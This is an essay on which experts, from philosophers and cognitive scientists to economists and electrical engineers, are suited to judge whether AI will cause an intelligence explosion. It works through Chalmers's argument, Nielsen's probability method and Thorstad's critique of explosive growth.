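# Which experts can judge whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion

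## The claim, its parts and the dispute over who can judge it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The idea goes back to the early 1960s, and for decades most academics paid it little attention. Those who did came from many fields and brought different kinds of evidence. Philosophers and cognitive scientists seem suited to judge whether a machine can match human thought, engineers whether there will be enough electricity, and economists whether better tools speed up research. An outsider who wants an expert verdict therefore has to decide first which experts to ask, and people who know the subject well disagree about that too.

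The term "intelligence explosion" and the core reasoning behind it come from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations of the passage omit this proviso.

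Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an explosion, but he was less sure about reaching such a machine. He thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good put the cost of simulating every neuron in a brain at about a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes". This was a thousandth of the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated value to the world, or about £100 million.

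### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt this reasoning as a set of numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

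1. People will build AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, superintelligence will follow within decades.

It follows that there will be superintelligence within centuries, give or take. Each line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop creating them.

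Chalmers calls premise 1 the equivalence premise and gives two arguments for it. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that a system that behaves this way counts as AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should produce it much faster. Chalmers defines intelligence here as behaviour and dispositions to behave, which lets him set aside the dispute over whether a machine that acts intelligently would really understand anything or be conscious. He allows that some nonphysical process might do part of the brain's work and that nobody could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as entirely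 settled.

Premise 2, the extension premise, depends on how AI is created. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. People can usually keep improving ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible at all, learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it, and that emulated brains, if they came first, would help researchers find an extendible method. An opponent would have to hold that humans are already at a peak with no easy path upward, or that humans can create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

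Premise 3, the amplification premise, sets out Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Suppose that each system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, where δ is a fixed number greater than 1. A hundredfold rise then takes at most log<sub>δ</sub> 100 generations, rounded up. If each generation gains 10%, that is 49 generations.

The claim depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes how the thesis might fail if a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed, whereas if the thesis held, the same machine and the same first step would lead to superintelligence. In defence of the thesis, Chalmers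 suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it compares two designers at a single moment and does not show whether the tenth round of improvement is harder to achieve than the first.

The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one can measure and compare across very different systems. Chalmers offers a version that doesn't need this assumption. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G can build systems with still more, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G does. For example, G might be programming ability and H scientific reasoning. In this version, an explosion in G is of limited interest unless H rises too, and whether it would is a question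 of fact.

Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent self-amplification. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish, which he considers the most serious of these obstacles. Correlation obstacles arise if explosive growth in one capacity does not bring growth in others that matter. Machines might, for example, become superb programmers but remain mediocre scientists. Manifestation obstacles, which he calls defeaters, can be situational, such as disasters and resource shortages, or motivational. People may choose not to build such machines or may prevent others from doing so, and the machines themselves may decline to create successors. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion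 would not happen. He concludes only that there is a prima facie case for an explosion and that the hypothesis deserves to be taken very seriously.

### The exchange over the right experts

Chalmers remarked that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken the great interest in the idea that one might have expected. Most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. That same year, someone on one of those forums asked what an outsider should make of academics' lack of interest.

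*What is bunk?* (2010) appeared on 8 May on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the future of AI. Its author, whom commenters address as SarahC, wanted a way to tell whether an unlikely-sounding claim deserves investigation when one lacks the background to refute it. SarahC thought that perpetual motion machines did not deserve investigation, but that the arrival of the singularity within 100 years might or might not be bunk. Outsiders usually defer to mainstream scientists in such cases because they suppose that at least one of them has examined the claim. But if every scientist dismisses it merely because other scientists do, SarahC argued, the dismissal carries no information. SarahC added that many climate scientists do take the time to answer global warming sceptics, but did not know whether any electrical engineers or computer scientists were spending time as sceptics of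 the singularity.

Electrical engineers encountered the idea early. Good's paper grew partly out of a talk at the January 1963 meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In June 2008 the institute's magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, ran a special report on the singularity that included *Singular Simplicity*, in which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the whole story wrong.

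A commenter posting as Roko objected to the choice of disciplines, saying that neither electrical engineering nor most of computer science was appropriate. Roko thought AI and cognitive science came closest, along with philosophy, and named four people qualified to debunk the singularity: Chalmers, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the computer scientists who wrote a standard textbook on AI. Another reader pointed out that Chalmers had supported the idea rather strongly.

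Roko gave no reason for ruling out the engineers and was not neutral. Elsewhere in the thread, Roko reported trying for a long time to debunk these ideas and ending up close to the views of the Singularity Institute, which ran workshops on them. Roko's list makes sense if the dispute is about whether a machine can think, but much less sense if it is about whether self-improvement could continue with finite laboratories and power stations. Another commenter in the *What is bunk?* thread, a former believer who claimed expertise in the subject, rejected the singularity on such practical grounds, arguing that nothing useful in science and engineering comes free and that every attempt to optimise something needs feedback from the real world.

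Two other remarks in the thread have held up better than the list of names. One commenter thought it was a mistake to look for refuters rather than for people who can find out whether such an idea is true, because an expert who sets out to debunk is as poor a source as one who is never sceptical. This objection applies equally to the original request for sceptics and to a list of potential debunkers. Another commenter noted that some claims have no obvious class of experts. People once deferred to theologians on whether God exists, but today the right experts might be analytic philosophers, or perhaps cognitive scientists or anthropologists, and the choice among them largely determines the answer.

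A third contributor offered a practical way round this, taken from a website that collected expert opinions. The site's method was to gather the leading experts on both sides and, if the answer was still unclear, split the issue into smaller ones and do the same for each. A critic replied that the site's lists were full of people with no relevant knowledge, such as Benjamin Franklin on the freezing of the dead. The criticism is fair, but it concerns how the site filled its lists. Splitting the issue makes such mistakes easier to catch, because it is easier to ask what someone knows about power supply than about the singularity.

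### Five questions in place of one

The intelligence explosion breaks down into five such issues, which line up fairly well with the parts of Chalmers's argument.

| Question | Counterpart in Chalmers | Disciplines with a prima facie claim |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: can a machine match human intellectual work? | Equivalence premise | Philosophy, cognitive science, neuroscience, AI research |
| Extension: can researchers push the methods that reach human level well beyond it? | Extension premise | AI research, other computer science, cognitive science |
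| Returns: does each improvement in AI speed up AI research enough to sustain or accelerate the next? | Amplification premise, with its proportionality thesis | Economics, AI research |
| Inputs: will chips, electricity, data and experiments suffice for the process to continue? | Resource limits, among the situational defeaters | Electrical engineering, computer science, economics |
| Timing: when would the process start, and how fast would it run? | The qualifiers "before long" and "soon after" | Forecasting, drawing on all the others |

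Philosophers have some standing to judge the possibility question because it partly concerns what would count as matching human thought and whether certain arguments are valid. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and checking such an argument is work for philosophers and logicians. But the emulation argument also rests on a claim about what brains are, which neuroscientists and cognitive scientists know more about. On extension, people who build learning systems have direct knowledge because they see what happens when they enlarge or modify those systems, while cognitive scientists can say whether human intelligence shows signs of being near a limit.

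The returns question concerns how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and whether further progress takes more effort as a field matures. Training in the philosophy of mind gives no special insight into this. Economists measure it in other industries and have built growth models around it, and AI researchers can observe it in their own laboratories. On inputs, electrical engineers know how fast chip output can grow and how soon a power station can come into service, while most philosophers do not. Electrical engineering, which Roko dismissed outright, therefore has one of the strongest claims to expertise on this part of the problem. No academic subject covers timing, but specialist forecasters have a claim to judge it based on their record of accuracy, whatever they studied.

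The match with Chalmers is loosest on inputs, which he covers in only a few sentences. He says that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of energy or some other resource, but that foreseeable energy supplies will probably suffice for many generations of AI+. He doesn't give the figures an engineer would want. He also concedes that the line between a shortage and an incapacity is blurry. If scarce computing power slows AI research, one person may call this a lack of inputs and another poor returns. An outsider comparing two experts needs to notice when they are using different names for the same problem.

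Chalmers was deliberately cautious about timing, and his premise allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an article he later marked obsolete, expected a singularity by 2021. In 2010, Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat above one half.

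He also distinguished between an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, which people often confuse. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years of designers' work, and that the designers themselves run on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so in theory infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. That is physically impossible, but the example still shows how someone could accept every premise about intelligence and have no settled view on pace, or the reverse.

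Some of Chalmers's obstacles, such as war, prohibition and a collective loss of motivation, fall outside the five questions, which cover only what would happen if people let the process run. Those obstacles are matters for people who study politics. Correlation obstacles fall within the five questions because superintelligence is defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, so a machine that was brilliant only at programming would not qualify.

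Some evidence suggests that experts do divide along these lines when responding to a specific argument. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gave two special issues to replies to Chalmers, and the guest editor, Uziel Awret, summarised the objections in *Introduction* (2012). The plan was to invite philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists, biologists and others. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield attacked the emulation argument, and so the possibility question. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked extension. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, predicted diminishing returns in design ability. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but thought Chalmers was tracking the wrong quantity, because what a whole economy of minds achieves together matters more than the intelligence of any single system.

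The symposium's few invited contributors cannot represent their fields. Finding the right discipline also might not settle the argument, since two AI researchers in the symposium disagreed. Aleksander held that people would not, in the foreseeable future, design machines that match people at designing machines, while Marcus Hutter believed that the singularity was near.

### How much each answer moves the result

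Separate answers to separate questions still have to add up to something. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from shortly before his 2011 book on open science, offered a simple method. He took Vinge's version of the claim and split it into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In event B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence. In event C, the result transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C cannot happen without B, nor B without A, the probability of C is a product:

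p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened.

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend, instead of picking values himself. He allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for both p(A) and p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B), so the product runs from 0.2% to just over 70%. Narrower ranges, which he thought more moderate, gave roughly 1% to 50%. He avoided extremes because people are habitually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, subjects who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. A very low or very high figure also takes knowledge to justify. Someone who puts human-level AI within a century at 1% needs a deep insight into how thought works and how computers differ, and Nielsen did not believe that anybody had one. The same test applies to experts, whose extreme figures are more credible on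 questions that their own discipline studies.

One reader of the post objected that there is no adequate measure of intelligence, so the calculation was like counting angels on a pin. Another argued that the formula's inputs are so uncertain that an honest range would come close to "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". Good had also warned in his paper, while discussing information retrieval, that it is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. The method is therefore better at showing where people disagree than at producing a credible estimate.

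The sharpest objection was that anyone can lower the total probability by adding steps. If someone splits p(C|B) into two smaller steps and gives each the same "reasonable" range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for the pair becomes 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen answered that the equation is an identity, so an extra step changes nothing if the two new probabilities multiply back to the old one. That is correct, but the objector was right about how people behave, since they tend to give every new step a middling probability out of caution. The remedy is to estimate each step assuming that all the earlier ones have succeeded, and to let some of the estimates be close to 1.

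The method carries over to the five questions. Timing works as a deadline, such as Nielsen's 100 years, and the other four questions become factors in a product. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that somebody puts possibility at 0.95, extension at 0.9 and inputs at 0.7, each on the assumption that the ones before it have come out favourably, and has no idea about returns. A pessimist on returns says 0.1 and an optimist says 0.6:

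0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.36

The probability of an intelligence explosion goes from about 6% to about 36%, depending on whom this person believes about returns. Now fix returns at 0.35 and let two philosophers argue about possibility, one holding out for 0.85 and the other for 0.95:

0.85 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.19

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.21

Their dispute may be profound, but it changes the answer by two percentage points. How much a dispute over one factor can change a product depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest figures that informed people defend for that factor. In this example the ratio is six for returns and about 1.1 for possibility.

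A discipline therefore matters most when its question is both decisive and widely disputed. Machine consciousness is widely disputed, but Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, so his conclusion doesn't depend on it and even the best expert on consciousness would not change the estimate. The question of possibility is decisive, because the claim fails if the answer is no, but hardly anyone in the invented example disputes it. The question of returns is both decisive and widely disputed, so an outsider should spend the most effort on finding an expert on returns.

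The ranking would change with other ranges. Nielsen's ranges for human-level AI and self-improvement were equally wide, both from 0.1 to 0.9. A reader who shared them would have had as much reason to consult a cognitive scientist about human-level AI as an economist about self-improvement.

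## Which parts philosophers can judge

Philosophers can contribute theories of mind, practice in analyzing arguments, and the study of how history, science and technology develop. The best-known philosophical objections to AI come from theories of mind. They apply to less of the claim about an intelligence explosion than their fame suggests, because the most famous one concerns what goes on inside machines, while an explosion depends on what machines can do.

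### Theories of mind

The American philosopher John Searle published that objection, the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rule book for arranging them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding any Chinese. A computer also only arranges symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. He still thought machines could think, because he considered brains to be machines and believed that an artificial device with the same causal powers could think too.

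A machine can be dangerous without malice, so the same reasoning offers only some comfort to people who fear superintelligence. If a computer understands nothing, it presumably wants nothing either, and so cannot be malicious. But a chess program doesn't want to win, in the sense that Searle cared about, and it still beats its opponents. Chalmers argues more generally that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

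Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the Singularity Institute, extended this reply to several objections. They did not assume that intelligent machines would be conscious, have thoughts about things in the way humans do, or run on a conventional computer design, so they concluded that the objections of Searle, Lucas, the philosophers Ned Block and Hubert Dreyfus, and the physicist Roger Penrose do not count against an intelligence explosion.

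Defining intelligence as performance answers Searle and Block, who allow that a machine might behave just as people do, but not Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose, who made the stronger claim that machines of a certain sort could not match human thinking at all. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanism of some kind, even if Penrose is right that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, or Dreyfus is right that it does not work by applying rules to symbols. If it is a mechanism, engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same processes.

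The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord gave a more technical version in the symposium on Chalmers's paper. Mathematicians have proved that some problems cannot be solved by any Turing machine, the standard model of a computer that follows step-by-step rules. Bringsjord held that people belong to a higher class than Turing machines, that ordinary AI does not, and that a machine can never create something of a higher class than its own. Chalmers replied that Bringsjord had given no argument for placing people in the higher class. If people belong to the lower class, it includes mice, apes and Einstein, and could also include machines cleverer than Einstein. The mathematics also doesn't rule out a computer building a higher-class device from physical processes that it can observe and manipulate. Philosophers and logicians are the right experts to check an exchange like this, and Chalmers has the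 stronger argument.

Once intelligence is defined as performance, philosophy of mind bears on whether an intelligence explosion is possible only where it predicts that machines will fail at some task. The frame problem, for example, is that a reasoner has to pick out the few facts that matter in a situation without having a separate rule for each fact that doesn't. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest in *Making AI Inevitable* that obstacles of this sort may go deeper than a shortage of training data. Perhaps they do, but people can find out by building systems and testing whether they can do the tasks.

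The extension and returns questions both assume that some systems are more intelligent than others, and philosophers can ask whether that comparison makes sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. Predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model. On the paper's alternative view, even the most capable AI may fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Sceptics therefore can't infer from such a failure that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and enthusiasts can't infer from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities. This does not rule out an explosion, since one version of Chalmers's argument needs only separate capacities, but an outsider should ask any speaker which capacity is supposed to explode.

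Theories of mind don't cover chips, electricity or dates. They matter a great deal for judging whether the outcome would be good, for instance whether people would survive having their minds copied into computers, but that is a separate question from whether an explosion will happen. Six of the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered in 2012 dealt mainly with consciousness or personal identity.

### Taking arguments apart

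Chalmers gave his argument as a talk in New York in 2009, before he published it. One philosopher in the audience complained that Chalmers had stated three premises without giving a positive reason for any of them, and had left it to everyone else to prove them wrong. The critic also said that Chalmers would not define his terms, that he was extrapolating from the growth of computing power, and that the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced his argument to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false.

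Chalmers answers most of this in the published paper. He defines the levels of AI and argues for each premise. He rejects extrapolation from hardware because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms. He also limits what counts as a defeater, and diminishing returns do not qualify. If they set in, the system never had the capacity to build a much better successor, so the premise is false even with the qualification "absent defeaters".

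The complaint about positive reasons still holds for the amplification premise, which depends on the proportionality thesis. The 2010 paper supports that thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average human. The 2012 reply adds little. In it, Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have come close to the greatest possible intelligence, given how many kinds of computation there are. He adds that even if it had, a machine that did in one second what took the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses five years would be close to superintelligence. Both points concern how much room there is above the human level, and don't show that each improvement makes the next one as large. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument, and says that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

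The symposium contains one good example of philosophical analysis changing an argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined a difficulty with Chalmers's evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, any intelligent beings that evolve will find themselves on a planet where it did. We can therefore infer little from human evolution about how hard the process is. Signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved it separately, are better evidence. Bostrom and Shulman concluded, in Awret's summary, that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable. Chalmers nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and based the equivalence premise mainly on brain emulation.

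A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers another useful test of Good's argument, which replaces the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teachers also train other teachers, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects, but that is a factual claim that the form of the argument cannot establish.

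Philosophers were no more united than anyone else on the overall verdict. Chalmers counted about four of the 26 articles as wholeheartedly endorsing the singularity and about seven as wholeheartedly rejecting it. None of the nine academic philosophers was a wholehearted believer, and only Bringsjord was a wholehearted sceptic. The eight AI researchers took firm sides more often, with three wholeheartedly for and two against. These counts need caution because the groups are tiny and Chalmers was sorting responses to his own paper. The same caution applies to his remark that four of the seven firm sceptics did not really engage with his arguments.

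One of the three AI researchers in favour was Jürgen Schmidhuber, who called his commentary *Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!* According to Chalmers, he wanted people to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. His main example was his own Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Chalmers's 2010 paper had cited this work in a footnote as a theoretical example of self-improvement, adding that nobody had yet implemented it. In 2012 Chalmers conceded that he lacked the expertise to assess it fully, advised caution about AI researchers who promote their own frameworks, and asked for evidence that a working version was feasible within the next century. A philosopher is well placed to notice that such evidence is missing, but judging it, if it arrives, takes someone who builds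 these systems.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The proportionality thesis eventually got the scrutiny that Chalmers had hoped for. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, but he attacks the assumptions about growth instead of raising the usual philosophical objections.

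How strong those assumptions are depends on the type of growth. If intelligence grew exponentially, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most advocates have in mind faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted such a curve to world population. The curve matched past data quite well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. He then gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would follow such a curve any better, and most of them rest on evidence from outside philosophy.

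| Reason for doubt | Argument | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Growth this fast over so long a range is improbable at the outset | Philosophy (theory of evidence) |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and replacing them with machines does not make the remaining ones easier | Economics |
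| Bottlenecks | If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster | Computer science, economics |
| Physical limits | The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars | Physics, electrical engineering |
| Intelligence lags behind computing power | Exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction | Computer science |

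The one philosophical reason does not settle the question by itself, because how improbable a claim looks depends on what it is compared with. Most growth processes level off, but Thorstad also reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Exponential growth over seven orders of magnitude has happened at least once, then, in a closely related quantity. The bottleneck argument is also weaker than it first seems, since making research ten times faster would still be a very large change.

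The last reason runs into a problem that Chalmers had noticed in 2010. If an argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. On the Elo scale for chess, for example, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same games, so we can't tell from them which scale measures intelligence. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential increase, and says that so far nobody has. He was writing in 2024, so anyone relying on that remark now has to check it against newer tests.

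Thorstad also makes two objections to Chalmers's comparison between Turing and the average human. First, it considers only a single, very early moment, before anyone had made the easy discoveries or used up any resources. Second, Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections succeed, and neither needs any data. Chalmers can reply that his thesis doesn't have to hold forever, only for the few dozen gains of 10% that make up a hundredfold rise. That narrows the disagreement considerably, but he still has no evidence about whether the thesis would hold for the fortieth generation.

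The other target is Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does the design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to the machine's level of intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I then grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and I reaches infinity in a finite time. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether improvement gets easier.

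Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: people could rapidly improve the first emulated brain, train machines on more text and run them on better hardware. But Bostrom does not show that these gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might be enough and that machines might apply their general reasoning to themselves. Thorstad says these merely restate the hope they are supposed to support. Philosophers are good at this kind of criticism, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about computers.

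Thorstad's argument from history is less secure. Bostrom supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad cites an economic estimate that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and infers that recalcitrance has risen. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance in terms of the effort per unit gained, and each doubling added more units than the last. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million, so if effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Recalcitrance would then fall roughly as 1/I<sup>0.8</sup> instead of 1/I, and in Bostrom's model that still leads to infinity in a finite time.

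Thorstad rightly says that nobody should measure intelligence in transistors. His conclusion survives if intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power, but it then depends almost entirely on that claim, which leaves unsettled what scale to measure intelligence on, and depends little on the economic estimate. On the returns question, philosophers can identify the quantity to measure, but an economist or an AI researcher has to measure it.

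### History and the course of technology

Fisher and Severini would give philosophers a larger role. They see the prominent disputes about the future of AI as fundamentally philosophical disagreements about history and technological change. They ask whether human-level AI would transform society at all, which is a broader question than whether it would cause an intelligence explosion. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and trace the division to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and anyone could recognise it, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove any of the answers, and they want far more philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists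 in the debate.

Their best example is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil holds that technology as a whole grows exponentially, because each technology takes over as the one before it levels off. Modis replies that the whole process follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Early data can hardly distinguish the two curves. When a standard S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the exponential it started on is only about 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 11%, and only at the halfway point is the exponential twice as high. The two sides disagree about the ceiling, so each can fit the same history. Modis's curves are not reliable guides either. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

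So philosophers of science can teach something about extrapolation that applies to optimists and sceptics alike. But the thesis goes too far in claiming that evidence can't help with any of the three questions. Fisher and Severini describe the third as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. To support the pessimistic side, they cite economists' finding that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. That measurement can't show what will happen once machines do the research, but it makes some answers more credible than others. On the first question, people can test machines on one kind of intellectual work after another, whatever they decide about whether machines understand.

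The thesis also fits some arguments for an intelligence explosion much better than others. Kurzweil's argument depends on a law of history continuing to hold, and historians and philosophers are the right people to ask whether such laws exist. Good's argument instead relies on a mechanism, in which machines take over the work of designing machines. A laboratory can observe the beginnings of this by recording how much faster its researchers work with each new generation of AI. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, that counts against an explosion, whatever the long-run history of technology looks like. Fisher and Severini leave disputes about resources and computational plateaus to technical experts, so the inputs question and much of the extension question are not for philosophers to judge.

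Fisher and Severini call for political theorists for a different reason. Companies and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, since each fears that a rival will get there first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The prediction therefore affects its own chances of coming true, which studying algorithms or power stations would not reveal. This effect bears on whether people will let the process run at all, which the five questions take for granted.

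## Which parts cognitive scientists can judge

Cognitive science combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science to study how minds perceive, learn, remember and reason. Since the field began, many of its researchers have understood thinking as a kind of computation. Cognitive scientists measure what people can do and look for what limits them, while philosophers can say what would count as matching human thought. Cognitive scientists therefore seem best placed to judge the possibility question and much of the extension question. In one survey of experts, cognitive science was the approach that respondents most often expected to contribute to human-level AI.

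Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether intelligence is one capacity or many. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. It may itself have several sources, such as working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), control of attention, and long-term memory. Either way, the pattern was found in people, whose brains are built much alike, and it may not hold for machines. Human test scores therefore can't rule out what Chalmers called correlation obstacles, where a machine's abilities don't rise together.

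### What human expertise suggests about machines

Research on what limits people is more useful for the extension question. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala uses it to ask how far AI could exceed people, and how easily. He begins with the argument that AI could not exceed people by much, because the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day. Forecasting one day further ahead then requires measurements twice as precise, and ten days further requires them to be about a thousand times as precise. A machine far more intelligent than any meteorologist might therefore forecast only slightly further ahead.

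Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve one's goals, and examines how human experts do this. Novices compare options one by one, whereas experts usually recognise a situation as familiar and so know at once what to aim for, what to expect and how to respond. In one case, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and unaffected by water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. When nothing familiar comes to mind, experts imagine how events might unfold. Expertise therefore consists mainly of recognising patterns and simulating outcomes, and Sotala asks whether machines could do each better.

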